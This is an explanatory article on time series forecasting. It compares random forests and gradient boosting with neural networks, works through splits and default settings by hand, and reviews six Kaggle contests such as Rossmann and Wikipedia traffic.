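# Tree ensembles versus neural networks for forecasting: the case for random forests and gradient boosting at default settings

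## How tree ensembles and neural networks turn past data into a forecast

Time series forecasting is the prediction of later values of a quantity, such as a shop's daily sales, from its earlier values and anything else known in advance. Tree ensembles and neural networks are two families of machine-learning methods used for it. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees, each of which sorts past cases into groups by yes/no questions and predicts the group's average outcome. The two main kinds are random forests and gradient boosting. A neural network passes the history of a series through layers of adjustable weights. Forecasters who need an off-the-shelf method often pick trees, and the usual case for doing so combines three claims: that trees win forecasting contests, that they win with default settings, and that they cost less to build and run. Each claim needs its own evidence. For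 example, a contest win is weak evidence for default settings if the winner spent weeks adjusting them.

### The benchmarks

Both families need to beat much simpler methods. One is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last value from the same point in the season, so next Wednesday's forecast is last Wednesday's sales. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that this forecast is optimal when each value depends only on the value one cycle earlier, plus random noise.

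Exponential smoothing, which dates from the 1950s and 1960s, keeps a running estimate of the current level and revises it after each observation:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights on older observations shrink. If sales on four successive days are 10, 12, 11 and 9, the level starts at 10 and α is 0.5, then the level rises to 11, stays there, and falls to 10, which is the forecast for every later day. This forecast lies between the last value, 9, and the plain average of the four days, 10.5. The chapter *Exponential Smoothing* presents the method as a compromise between those two approaches, since it uses many past observations but gives the recent ones more weight. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, each with its own smoothing parameter.

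Both benchmarks use only the past values of the series. They cannot use other information that a table can include, such as a promotion starting on Friday.

### From a series to a table

Tree software takes a table as input rather than a time series. Each row is a past case, with columns (features) that describe the case and another column, the target, that holds the outcome. *M5 Competition*, a tutorial for the Python library Temporian, which prepares time-stamped data, shows how to convert real sales data into such a table. The M5 competition was a 2020 contest to forecast 28 days of sales for about 3,000 products in 10 Walmart stores. Its sales file has 30,490 rows, one for each product in each store, and 1,941 daily columns.

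The first step turns that file on its side, so that each row is one series on one date. For the full data this makes about 59 million rows. The second step adds columns computed from earlier dates, and the third adds the target by copying a later day's sales back into the row. Three rows for one food product in a Wisconsin store, with a few of the columns, look like this:

| Date (2011) | Sales that day | Day before | Seven days before | Average of last 7 days | Target: next day | Target: 7 days later |
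|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun 27 Feb | 48 | 47 | 38 | 40.1 | 30 | 34 |
| Mon 28 Feb | 30 | 48 | 36 | 39.3 | 42 | 29 |
| Tue 1 Mar | 42 | 30 | 29 | 41.1 | 39 | 29 |

The first row's next-day target, 30, is the second row's sales figure. On Sunday evening, the seasonal naive benchmark for Monday would have been 36, the previous Monday's sales. Actual sales on Monday were 30.

The tutorial's table has 40 input columns. They include lagged sales, the department's recent sales, and averages, totals and standard deviations over windows of 7 to 84 days. Other columns give the day of the week, the month, the department, category, store and state, and holidays and other events on the current date and five days ahead. The tutorial loads prices but makes no column of them. Many leading M5 entrants did use price, often as a percentage change, according to *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski,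 Wang and colleagues, 2021), an analysis mostly by Amazon researchers of why trees did so well in that contest. A promotion can be encoded as a column of zeros and ones.

Apart from the target, a row may hold only what the forecaster will know on the row's date. That includes past sales and next week's holidays and planned prices, but not next week's sales. A model trained on a table that breaks this rule looks excellent in testing but performs worse in use. Januschowski and colleagues warn that even rescaling a column can leak future values if the scale is calculated from the whole history.

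### Forecasting several days ahead

A shop that orders stock four weeks out needs 28 forecasts, and there are two standard ways to get them from a table.

Direct forecasting trains one model for each horizon, or number of days ahead. The models use the same input columns, but each has a different target. Temporian's code, for example, builds 27 target columns, for 1 to 27 days ahead, and grows a separate set of trees for each. The error on held-out rows rises from 12.7 units for the next day to 18.1 for the 27th, as expected, since the latest known sales figure is further from the day being forecast.

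Recursive forecasting trains a single model to predict only the next day. To go further, the forecaster enters the model's first forecast into the table as if it were real sales, recomputes the lags and averages, and runs the model again for the second day. With the tutorial's columns, all the single-day sales figures in the row would be forecasts by the 16th day. Errors can therefore compound, since a first forecast that is too high raises the inputs to the second. But the forecaster trains and maintains one model instead of 28, and each day's row has its own calendar and price columns. Direct models avoid the feedback but learn each horizon separately, so the forecast for day 12 can jump relative to days 11 and 13 for no good reason.

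### One split by hand

Suppose a product sold 10, 12, 11 and 9 units on four past days without a promotion, and 20, 22, 18 and 24 units on four past days with one. The average over all eight days is 15.75. If the forecast were 15.75 for every day, the squared errors would add up to 245.5.

A decision tree looks for the question that reduces this total of squared errors the most. Splitting on promotion gives one group with an average of 10.5 and another with an average of 21. The squared errors, measured from each group's average, now add up to 25. Suppose the table also has a weekend column, and the weekend days are those that sold 12, 9, 22 and 18. Splitting on weekend gives averages of 15.25 and 16.25 and reduces the original total by only 2, so the software chooses promotion. It then repeats the search inside each group until a stopping rule applies. For a numeric column such as price,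 the software sorts the rows by price and tests the cut points in order.

To forecast a future day, the tree follows the answers down to a final group, called a leaf. The forecast for a day with a promotion is 21. Because the forecast is an average of past outcomes, a single tree cannot continue a rising trend beyond the values in its training data.

### Averaging trees and adding them

A single tree grown until its leaves are small closely fits the noise in its data. A random forest reduces this problem by growing many trees and averaging their forecasts. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the rows, usually with only a random subset of the columns available at each split. Suppose the first tree draws 10, 10, 12 and 9 from the days without a promotion and 20, 24, 24 and 18 from the days with one, so it forecasts 10.25 and 21.5. A second tree draws 12, 11, 11 and 9, and 20, 22, 18 and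 18, so it forecasts 10.75 and 19.5. The average forecast is 10.5 without a promotion and 20.5 with one. Over hundreds of trees, the quirks of the individual samples largely cancel. The trees don't depend on each other, so a computer can grow them all at the same time.

Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence and adds them up. It starts from a constant forecast, fits a small tree to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the forecast, and repeats. The model is a sum:

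forecast = starting value + tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree K

*Introduction to Boosted Trees*, in the documentation for the widely used boosting package XGBoost, explains that random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model and differ only in how the software trains them. LightGBM, a rival package, lists random forest as one of the boosting types on its *Parameters* page.

The value that a boosted tree assigns to a leaf is

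w = −G / (H + λ)

G is the sum, over the rows in the leaf, of the slope of the loss with respect to the current forecast. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. H is the sum of the second derivatives, which measure how quickly each slope changes. λ (lambda) is a penalty, chosen by the user, that shrinks leaf values towards zero. Adding w to the forecast of every row in the leaf changes the total loss by about Gw + ½Hw². With a penalty of ½λw² added, the sum is lowest where G + (H + λ)w = 0, which gives the formula. Chen and Guestrin (2016) set out the full derivation in *XGBoost*.

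In the promotion example the loss is the squared error, so the slope is 2 × (forecast − actual) and the second derivative is 2. Boosting starts from the mean, 15.75. On the four days without promotion this forecast is too high by 5.75, 3.75, 4.75 and 6.75, or 21 in all. So G is 42, H is 8 and, with λ at 0, the leaf value is −42/8 = −5.25. The same calculation gives +5.25 for the promotion leaf. With no penalty, each leaf value is the average of actual − forecast over the days in that leaf. Setting λ to 1 would shrink the two values to ±42/9, about ±4.67.

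The software does not add the whole correction. It first multiplies it by the learning rate, here 0.1, so after one round the forecasts are 15.75 − 0.525 = 15.225 without promotion and 15.75 + 0.525 = 16.275 with it. The next round starts from these figures and closes another tenth of the remaining gap, which gives 14.75 and 16.75. After 10 rounds the forecasts stand at 12.33 and 19.17, and after 50 at 10.53 and 20.97, close to the group averages. Such small steps look wasteful when there is one column and one obvious split. With forty columns they limit the influence of any single tree and leave room for later trees, which may split on other columns, to improve the forecast. (LightGBM itself would make no split at all here, since by default it wants at least 20 rows in a leaf.)

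The same G and H decide where to split. Chen and Guestrin score a candidate split into a left and a right group as

gain = ½ [ G_L² / (H_L + λ) + G_R² / (H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)² / (H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

where γ (gamma) is a fixed charge for each extra leaf. For the promotion split, G is 42 on one side and −42 on the other, H is 8 on both, and with λ and γ at 0 the gain is 220.5. That is exactly the fall in squared error from 245.5 to 25. A split with a negative gain is not worth making.

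Gradient boosting uses only the slope and second derivative of the loss, so a user can change the loss and keep the rest of the algorithm. LightGBM includes a Tweedie loss, which suits sales with many zeros, and a quantile loss, which trains the model to forecast, for example, the level that sales will stay below nine times in ten. A random forest can produce a range without a special loss. The promotion leaf holds the outcomes 18, 20, 22 and 24, and their spread gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty around 21. Amazon's forests made probabilistic forecasts in a similar way.

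Gradient boosting has also borrowed a technique from random forests. XGBoost can train each tree on a random subset of the columns, and its users told Chen and Guestrin that this reduces overfitting (fitting noise in the training data) even more than sampling the rows does.

### What a neural forecasting model does differently

With trees, a person chooses the input columns beforehand, such as the average of the last seven days' sales. A neural forecasting model can take the raw sequence of recent sales, along with calendar and price information, and learn its own way to summarize it. The summary depends on the network's weights, which training adjusts by gradient descent. Each step computes the forecast error on a batch of examples, calculates how the error would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Training repeats this step many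 thousands of times.

The same eight days can illustrate one training step of a neural network. In about the smallest possible network, the forecast is 15.75 + b × promotion, where promotion is 0 or 1 and the weight b starts at 0. At that starting point, the slope of the mean squared error with respect to b is −5.25. Subtracting 0.1 times the slope from b raises it to 0.525, so the forecast for a promotion day becomes 16.275, the same as after one round of boosting.

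If promotion is coded as 0 or 100 instead, the slope becomes −525, the same step size moves b to 52.5, and the forecast for a promotion day jumps to 5,265.75. The change would not affect a tree, which needs only a cut somewhere between 0 and 100. Input scaling therefore matters a lot for networks and, as Januschowski and colleagues note, hardly at all for trees. The problem is worse in sales data than in this toy case, since one product may sell two units a day and another two thousand. A common remedy is to divide each series by its own average and multiply the forecast by that average at the end. Januschowski and colleagues report that handling the scale of past sales correctly is a substantial difficulty when the network also has to output probabilities.

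The user must also choose an architecture, or how the layers connect. DeepAR reads the history one day at a time, carries an internal state forward, and forecasts recursively by feeding sampled sales back in. MQCNN slides filters along the series and outputs quantiles for all horizons at once, which makes it a direct method. N-BEATS sends a whole window of past values through a deep stack of layers. In 2021, Januschowski and colleagues saw no dominant architecture and found that lessons from adjusting MQCNN did not carry over easily to DeepAR.

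A model like DeepAR also needs an output distribution, the family of probability curves from which it draws its forecasts. The default in the tested version was the Student-t, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails that allows fractions and negative numbers. The negative binomial allows only whole numbers from zero up, which matches unit sales. On the M5 data, changing only the distribution from the Student-t to the negative binomial turned a poor DeepAR forecast into a respectable one.

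### Global and local models

Forecasters normally use exponential smoothing as a local model, estimating a separate α for each series from that series alone. A global model trains on many series at once and uses one set of trees or weights for all of them. Most tree ensembles and neural networks in the modern contests are global. Temporian's tutorial stacks 80 series into one table and gets 150,720 training rows, whereas a local model for one product in one store would have fewer than 1,900.

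A global model can apply to one product what it has learned from others. A product that has never been on promotion can still get a sensible promotion forecast if similar products have been promoted. However, the model must be able to distinguish fast sellers from slow ones. A tree uses the lag and average columns to put them in different leaves, while a network usually relies on rescaling each series. Both trees and networks can be global, so part of a global tree ensemble's lead over local exponential smoothing may come from the pooled data.

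Pooling matters most for products with little or no sales history, because a local model has almost no data to learn from. In the early 2010s, Amazon forecast sales of these products with random forests, which could use product information without heavy preparation and learn from the records of related products. Januschowski and colleagues write that deep-learning models eventually did better, but only after "intense research".

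## Default settings and why tree ensembles tolerate them

After building a table of features, a forecaster still has to choose hyperparameters, such as the number of trees and the learning rate. Tree software provides default values for nearly all of them, so a model will train even if the user specifies none. This does not guarantee good forecasts, and people who recommend trees "at default settings" do not all mean the same thing.

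### Three meanings of "default"

Untouched defaults are the values a package uses if the user sets none. Carried-over settings are values that someone tuned on other data for an earlier project or contest and that the user copies without further tuning. Black-box use means tuning an algorithm's settings, sometimes for weeks, without changing its code.

Januschowski and colleagues draw on all three in explaining why trees did well in the M5 contest. They say the defaults in LightGBM and XGBoost are so good that a first attempt is often competitive. They also say that lessons about LightGBM settings carry over easily from one contest to the next, and that none of the top entrants reported changing the packages' code. By contrast, the neural hybrid that won the M4 contest in 2018 needed highly custom code. The unchanged code is good evidence that the tree software is mature. But most M5 teams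 spent their time on tuning, features and ensembling (combining several models), so their results support using the packages as black boxes but provide little evidence about untouched defaults.

Even at default settings, the user still chooses the columns, the loss, and whether to forecast directly or recursively. LightGBM and XGBoost both minimize squared error by default, although many M5 entrants preferred the Tweedie loss. For slow-selling products, the choice of loss may matter more than any other.

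### The values themselves

The two boosting packages use these defaults for regression:

| Setting | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Largest tree | 31 leaves, any depth | depth 6, so at most 64 leaves |
| Smallest leaf | 20 rows | 1 row |
| Penalty λ on leaf values | 0 | 1 |
| Rows and columns used per tree | all | all |

XGBoost's Python wrapper builds 100 trees by default. A record of an older version on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments, also lists 100 trees, but with a learning rate of 0.1 and a depth of 3.

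XGBoost's penalty partly offsets its tiny minimum leaf size. With squared-error loss, each row adds 1 to H, so when λ is 1, the average error in a leaf of n rows is multiplied by n/(n + 1). A leaf with one row gets half of the unpenalized correction, and a leaf with 20 rows gets 95% of it.

Random forest packages differ even more. The usual Python version is scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor*. In R, ranger is popular, and the documentation of tidymodels, a collection of R modelling packages, gives its column and node-size defaults. Quantargo, an R teaching site, lists defaults for the older R package randomForest and for Spark, a system for computing on many machines. *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (2018), a literature review, gives 5 rows as the typical node size for regression.

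| Setting | scikit-learn | ranger | randomForest | Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 100 | 500 | 500 | 20 |
| Columns tried at each split | all | square root of the total | one third | one third |
| With 40 columns in the table | 40 | 6 | about 13 | about 13 |
| Node size | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

All four are called random forests, but scikit-learn's default version samples only the rows. Its documentation describes this as equivalent to bagged trees, an older method that averages trees without sampling columns.

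Defaults also vary by version and distributor. In April 2017 LightGBM cut its minimum leaf size from 100 rows to 20 and its maximum number of leaves per tree from 127 to 31, and raised the number of trees from 10 to 100. scikit-learn raised its default forest size from 10 trees to 100 in version 0.22. XGBoost's defaults may change between versions, according to its R help page. Amazon Web Services packages LightGBM with a minimum leaf size of 3 rows and a depth limit of 6. A result for "LightGBM at defaults" is therefore hard to interpret without the version and distributor.

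### Why trees need little adjustment

A tree's splits depend only on the order of the values in a column. If a tree separates prices of $2.99 and below from prices of $3.49 and above, the same rows fall on each side when the user records the prices in cents or takes their logarithms, so the user doesn't need to rescale columns or transform skewed ones. Networks are sensitive to scale, as the earlier example of promotion coded as 0 or 100 showed. The blog post *The unreasonable effectiveness of decision trees for tabular data* adds that transformations such as logarithms also change how networks train.

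This freedom applies to the inputs, not the target. A 10% miss gives a squared error of 40,000 on a product that sells 2,000 units a day and 0.04 on one that sells 2. In a global model that minimizes squared error, almost all the gain comes from splits that help the best sellers. Users of both trees and networks need to rescale the sales figures or choose another loss.

Trees can also handle missing values. At each split, XGBoost and scikit-learn's forest try sending the rows with missing values to either side and store the better direction. Suppose a product sold 20 and 22 units on days when it cost $3 or less, 10 and 12 on days when it cost more, and 11 on a day with no recorded price. Grouping the unpriced day with the expensive days gives a total squared error of 4, compared with about 71 for grouping it with the cheap days, so the split sends missing prices to the expensive side. If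 a column had no missing values in training, scikit-learn sends later ones to the side that received more training rows. Amazon's forests of the early 2010s had a separate third branch for missing values, according to Januschowski and colleagues.

A neural network cannot multiply a missing value by a weight, so depending on the architecture, the user may have to fill each gap, often with zero or an average, and add a column that flags the filled rows. Trees save this work only if the user codes missing values as missing. LightGBM treats zero as an ordinary number by default, so zero sales recorded because the shelf was empty count as a day without demand.

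Irrelevant columns do limited harm because a tree splits on the column with the largest gain. In the promotion example of the previous section, splitting on promotion reduced the total squared error by 220.5 and splitting on weekend reduced it by 2, so the tree ignored weekend. Amazon's forecasters found that removing noisy columns made their random forests faster but didn't necessarily improve accuracy. In a network, a useless column adds noise to the forecast until training has pushed its weights close to zero, which takes data.

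How well a random forest ignores noise columns depends on its default settings. Suppose only one of 40 columns is informative. By default, ranger samples 6 columns at each split, so the informative column is available only 15% of the time. In randomForest it is available about a third of the time, and in scikit-learn it always is. When it is not available, the tree must split on a noise column or stop. Averaging over many trees reduces some of the resulting error. In any package, a noise column can also give the best split by chance near the bottom of a tree, where few rows remain. LightGBM's default minimum of 20 rows per leaf reduces that risk.

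Adding trees doesn't make a forest overfit. Suppose each tree's forecast has variance σ² from the random sampling, and the forecasts of any two trees have correlation ρ. Then the average of B trees has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

With σ² at 1 and ρ at 0.5, the variance is 0.55 for 10 trees, 0.505 for 100 and 0.501 for 500. No term grows with B, so extra trees only add computing time. Going from 10 trees to 100, as scikit-learn did with its default, is well worth it, but going from 100 to 500 reduces the variance by less than 1%. A forest can still overfit through its other settings, for example when it grows trees down to single rows of noisy sales, and adding trees will not fix that.

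Unlike random forests, boosting can overfit if it adds too many trees. Each new tree fits the remaining errors, which eventually are mostly noise. The standard safeguard is early stopping, which halts training when the error on held-out rows has not improved for a set number of rounds. It is off by default in LightGBM. Neural networks also start to fit noise if they train for too long.

### Where the defaults break

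In the promotion example, each round of boosting closed a tenth of the gap between the forecast and the group average. With a learning rate η, the share of the gap left after K rounds is (1 − η)^K. LightGBM's defaults, a rate of 0.1 and 100 rounds, leave 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Lowering the rate to 0.01, as contest write-ups often suggest, while keeping 100 rounds leaves 37% of the gap. The forecast for a promotion day is then 19.1 instead of 21.

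A rate of 0.01 needs about 1,050 rounds to match the default, and XGBoost's rate of 0.3 needs only 30. The formula is exact only when every tree makes the same splits, but it shows why the two settings have to change together. It also explains why LightGBM raised its default number of rounds in 2017, since the old default of 10 left about 35% of the gap unclosed at a rate of 0.1. Copying a learning rate without its number of trees can be worse than keeping the defaults.

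The boosting defaults don't adapt to the size of the table either. On the 59 million rows of the full M5 table, a tree with 31 leaves has an average of 1.9 million rows per leaf, which leaves little room for detail about single products. On a small table, the minimum leaf size is the problem. A split in LightGBM needs at least 20 rows on each side, or 40 in all. A company with three years of monthly sales has 36 rows, so LightGBM cannot split at all. It forecasts the three-year average for every future month, whatever columns the user has built. Lags make this worse, because a column with sales 12 months earlier is blank for the first year.

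LightGBM requires at least 20 rows per leaf by default, so a tree fitted to 60 monthly rows can have at most three leaves. A leaf for December alone needs 20 Decembers, which takes 20 years of data from one series but only one year from 20 products pooled in a global model. With AWS's minimum of 3 rows, one series would need three years. LightGBM's default can therefore be harmless in a global model and ruin a local one. Scikit-learn's histogram-based boosting also defaults to 100 rounds and 31 leaves, and its OpenML description recommends lowering the leaf minimum when there are fewer than a few hundred rows.

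When LightGBM first prepares the data, it drops by default any columns it cannot split under the current minimum leaf size. Those columns stay out if the user then tries smaller minimums on the same prepared data.

### Trends

Like a single tree, a forest cannot forecast above the highest outcome in its training data. For example, if a series rises by one unit a day from 1 to 100 and the date is the only column, a scikit-learn forest at default settings forecasts about 99.4 for both day 101 and day 200. Each tree's last leaf holds the latest day in that tree's random sample, which is day 100 in about 63% of samples and a little earlier in the rest.

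LightGBM does worse here because it requires at least 20 rows per leaf, so days 81 to 100 share a leaf in every tree. Boosting moves their common forecast towards the group average, 90.5, and the forecast for tomorrow is about 10 units below today's sales. Adding yesterday's sales as a column doesn't help, since the largest lags belong to the same 20 days. With several columns, a boosted sum can rise somewhat above the largest past value, but it is still flat beyond the range of the training data. A network can continue a line beyond that range, but the slope may be wrong.

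One remedy is differencing, or forecasting the change from one day to the next. In this example every change is +1, which the trees learn easily, and adding the changes to the last value gives 101, 102 and so on. But errors in the forecast changes also add up over the horizon. If each day's sales carry independent noise, the difference between two days has twice the noise variance of a single day. A series that grows by a constant percentage needs differences of logarithms, because its daily changes keep growing too.

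Another remedy is to estimate the trend first, fit the trees to what remains, and add the two forecasts together. The winner of the 2015 Rossmann contest on drugstore sales corrected for trend separately. März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, point out that this approach suits series without a clear trend poorly, that it is hard to maintain for thousands of series, and that a separate trend model for each series cannot learn from the others. When they removed a cubic trend and the seasonal pattern from four monthly data sets before applying LightGBM to each series, the error rose on all four. On Australian retail turnover, total absolute error rose from 9.0% to 10.9% of turnover, compared with 6.1% for automatic exponential smoothing. This may be because a cubic curve can bend sharply after the last observation.

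LightGBM can also fit a straight line inside each leaf instead of a constant, but this option is off by default. It uses much more memory and doesn't work with the absolute-error loss, and its documentation recommends rescaling the columns first, which trees normally don't require.

Hyper-Trees, the method that März and Rasul propose, change what the trees predict. An autoregressive model forecasts a series as a weighted sum of its recent values:

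forecast = θ₁ × latest value + θ₂ × value before that + …

The classical version estimates one fixed set of weights for each series. In a Hyper-Tree, boosted trees output the weights, which can differ by month, store type or holiday. The formula then uses those weights to compute the forecast. For the rising series, weights of 2 and −1 give 2 × 100 − 99 = 101, then 102, and so on. The trees only have to output these two constants, so the forecast can keep rising with the series.

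Training still uses G and H from the previous section. The slope of the loss with respect to θ₁ is its slope with respect to the forecast times the latest value. The software passes these slopes back to the trees. Ordinary boosting grows a separate tree for each weight, so the amount of computation grows with the number of lags. In a variant called Hyper-TreeNet, the trees output a single number, and a small neural network turns it into all the weights.

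März and Rasul compared these models at mostly default settings. In the table below, an error of 1 means the model did as well as automatic exponential smoothing. M3 Yearly has 645 short annual series that mostly follow trends. The Rossmann data has daily sales for 1,115 stores, with promotions and holidays.

| Model | M3 Yearly | Rossmann |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM without lag columns | 4.16 | 0.43 |
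| LightGBM with lag columns | 1.87 | 0.35 |
| Hyper-Tree, autoregressive | 1.84 | 0.35 |
| Hyper-TreeNet, autoregressive | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| Hyper-Tree, exponential smoothing | 1.38 | not run |

The trend limit hurts plain LightGBM on the annual series, where its error is about four times that of exponential smoothing. Adding lag columns recovers most of the loss. The best Hyper-Tree on these series uses exponential smoothing with a linear trend as its formula, but it is still less accurate than exponential smoothing alone. With an autoregressive formula, the plain Hyper-Tree hardly improves on LightGBM with lag columns, but Hyper-TreeNet lowers the error by about 17%. On the Rossmann data, where promotions and store features carry much of the information, ordinary LightGBM with lags is as good as any Hyper-Tree. Hyper-Trees also require the user to choose the formula.

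### How much tuning forests and boosting reward

A random forest has few settings, and they are fairly independent. The user can grow as many trees as time allows, which leaves mainly the number of columns per split, the sample size and the node size to choose. In boosting, the learning rate, the number of trees and the size of each tree all affect how closely the model fits the training data, so a good value for one depends on the others.

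*Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2019) measured how much an algorithm gains when tuned values replace the defaults. Random forests gained the least of the six algorithms compared, and XGBoost gained considerably more. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (Koster and Sigrist, 2026) reports that the two XGBoost settings with the most to gain were the learning rate and the booster. The booster setting selects the kind of model, and one option replaces the trees with linear functions, so part of XGBoost's gain comes from giving up trees on data that don't suit them.

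In their own experiments on boosting with LightGBM's algorithm, Koster and Sigrist varied nine settings on 59 data sets. They found that all nine could materially affect accuracy, that no small group mattered more than the rest, and that the defaults often gave very inaccurate models. The disagreement over which settings matter may come partly from the packages, since XGBoost's default learning rate of 0.3 is high and leaves more room for improvement than LightGBM's 0.1. Neither study used forecasting data.

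These findings seem to conflict with the usual praise of boosted trees. März and Rasul, citing Januschowski and colleagues, list relative insensitivity to hyperparameters among the reasons for their success in forecasting. Both can be right if boosted trees are insensitive compared with neural networks. An untuned boosted model may be much less accurate than a tuned one and still beat an untuned network, whose user also has to choose an architecture, a way of scaling the data and often an output distribution.

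## Six Kaggle forecasting contests, 2014 to 2018

The claim that trees win forecasting contests rests partly on results from Kaggle, a website where companies post data and offer prizes for the best predictions. Entrants upload forecasts, see how they score on part of the hidden outcomes, and revise. The final ranking uses outcomes they got no feedback on. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021), in *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, found nine forecasting contests on the site and reviewed six, leaving out two academic contests with published results and one in which no series had more than seven observations.

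| Contest | Series | Horizon | Outside information | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales (2014) | 3,331, weekly | 1–39 weeks | Holidays, markdowns, temperature, fuel and consumer prices, unemployment | Exponential smoothing and other statistical methods |
| Walmart Stormy Weather (2015) | 255, daily | 1–7 days | Weather | Smooth baseline plus linear regression |
| Rossmann (2015) | 1,115, daily | 1–48 days | Promotions, holidays, closures, weather, Google searches | XGBoost |
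| Wikipedia traffic (2017) | About 145,000, daily | 12–42 days | None beyond the page's address | Recurrent neural networks |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | About 210,000, daily | 1–16 days | Promotions, holidays, events, oil prices | LightGBM and neural networks |
| Recruit Restaurant (2018) | 821, daily | 1–39 days | Reservations, holidays | LightGBM, XGBoost and neural networks |

Tree ensembles alone won only one of the six contests, and neural networks alone won another. Statistical methods won the first two, and mixtures of tree ensembles and neural networks won the last two. Every winner combined several models and used information from across series. Among the top-25 entries whose methods are known, random forests appear only in mixtures with other models.

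### The two Walmart contests

In the first contest, entrants forecast the weekly sales of 81 departments in 45 Walmart stores from 33 months of history. The main difficulty was estimating seasonality, especially holiday effects, from so few years of data. The winner arranged each department's sales in a table with one column per store and applied a truncated singular value decomposition, which rewrites the table as a sum of patterns and keeps only the strongest few. This preserves holiday peaks that many stores share and removes most of the noise in individual stores. The winner then forecast each cleaned series separately, mostly with classical methods, and averaged the results. One of these models, exponential smoothing on the cleaned and seasonally adjusted series, would have won the contest on its own.

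The top eight entrants all shifted the data so that holidays lined up from year to year. The third-placed entrant did little else, forecasting with a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year, adjusted for growth and warm days. Its error was only 4% above the winner's. The highest-placed entry known to use boosting, which combined it with linear regression, came tenth.

Stormy Weather was barely a forecasting contest, because entrants could see sales from both before and after the periods they had to predict. Walmart removed the sales from the three days on either side of each extreme weather event and asked entrants to fill the gaps, a task that suited smoothing. The winner fitted a flexible curve through time to each series, then used one linear regression across all series to model the deviations from those curves using weekends, holidays and weather. The weather data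 helped little, even though it recorded the actual weather rather than a forecast. An XGBoost ensemble came third.

Statistical methods won Store Sales and Stormy Weather but none of the later contests, partly because of timing. XGBoost came out after the first contest, and by the second nobody had worked out how to adapt it to time series. Bojer and Meldgaard also point to the data, since Store Sales had smooth, highly aggregated series and outside variables that carried little information, and Stormy Weather had few series to pool. They consider it impossible to say whether statistical methods would win the same contests again.

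### Rossmann: gradient boosting with hand-built features

Rossmann, a German drugstore chain, asked for forecasts of six weeks of daily sales for each of its 1,115 stores. The winner, Gert Jacobusse, used XGBoost and put nearly all the effort into the model's input columns. Jacobusse (2015) sorts these columns into three main groups in *Winning Model Documentation*.

- Recent sales: each store's median, mean and spread over the last quarter, half-year, year and two years. Jacobusse also calculated these separately by day of the week, promotion and holiday.
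- Day counters: the number of days before, into or after an event, such as a promotion, the summer holidays, a store's refurbishment or the opening of a competitor.
- Trend: for each store, a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) on the day number, the day of the week and promotions. Its purpose was to carry the store's trend into the six forecast weeks, which trees cannot do on their own.

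The model overfitted when it used all the columns at once, so Jacobusse trained more than 500 models on random selections of columns and scored every pair of them, roughly 125,000 in all, on the last six weeks of known sales. Pooling the columns of the best models into a single model worked very well, and the final ensemble combined it with two models whose columns Jacobusse had picked by hand. The ensemble also included models trained only on May to September and models that ignored the most recent month. Those that ignored the most recent month were almost as accurate as the others, which Jacobusse took as a sign that Rossmann's sales were fairly stable.

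Jacobusse paid far less attention to the hyperparameters, copying them from a public script and changing only two. The number of trees went from 3,000 to 5,000, and the share of columns available to each tree fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Jacobusse clearly won with mostly copied settings, but this is poor evidence for using the defaults, which would have given only 100 trees. The only setting Jacobusse reports leaving at its default is the ridge regression penalty.

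Most of the single XGBoost models scored around 0.105, which means their forecasts were typically off by about 10.5%. Combining models improved on the best single model by around 5%. Jacobusse says XGBoost was quite good without any feature engineering and describes the rest as fine-tuning. No other type of model helped, either alone or in the ensemble.

A neural network came third, the first to reach the top three in one of these contests. *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* (Guo and Berkhahn, 2016) describes its main idea. The network learns a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each store, weekday, month and so on. Stores that respond alike get similar numbers, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others. The network did not use past sales as input.

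### Wikipedia: recurrent networks with few features

Entrants in the Wikipedia contest had to forecast daily views for about 145,000 combinations of page and traffic type. They had the past views and whatever they could read from a page's address, such as its language, but no data on promotions or prices. Neural networks took six of the top eight places.

The winner, Arthur Suilin, used a recurrent encoder and decoder. The encoder condenses a page's history into an internal state, from which the decoder forecasts recursively, much as DeepAR does. Suilin took logarithms of the views and rescaled each series separately. Because rescaling hides whether a page is popular, Suilin added the median number of views as an input. The documentation for the winning code, *kaggle web traffic* (Suilin, 2018), lists only a handful of other inputs, including the day of the week, the country and the strength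 of the yearly and quarterly patterns.

Recurrent networks gradually lose information about the distant past, which matters when traffic repeats from year to year. Suilin first built a complex mechanism for looking back at selected days, then replaced it with columns holding the views from a quarter, half a year and a year earlier, which worked slightly better. A forecaster would build the same kind of lag feature for a tree. The network needed much less feature work than Jacobusse's trees, but Suilin still had to supply the yearly pattern by hand.

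Suilin's automated hyperparameter search found that the best models had quite different settings but about the same accuracy, although Suilin had expected one clear optimum. Four of them scored between 0.3549 and 0.3552 in the search, with input histories ranging from 84 to 269 days and layer widths from 122 to 243 units.

This is a counterexample to the idea that networks always need delicate tuning. However, it shows that many tuned settings were equally good, which doesn't mean an untuned network would have done well. Suilin's optimizer also set the learning rate automatically, so the search didn't have to find one. When he later switched to a standard optimizer without tuning it, the model no longer reproduced the contest result, and he suspected the learning rate was the cause.

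Training was also unstable. The same network could do well or fail completely depending on its random starting weights, and its accuracy swung widely from one training step to the next. Scores on past data were a poor guide to which step would forecast best, so early stopping did not help. Suilin trained three networks, saved each at 10 points late in training and averaged the 30 sets of forecasts. The code needed a graphics processor.

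Other entrants reached similar accuracy with convolutional and plain feedforward networks. The second-placed entry combined networks with boosted trees and linear regression, and used extensive feature engineering. A much simpler method came eighth, with an error about 6% above the winner's. It forecast the predictable pages with Kalman filters, a classical way of updating an estimate after each observation, and the noisy pages with medians of recent views.

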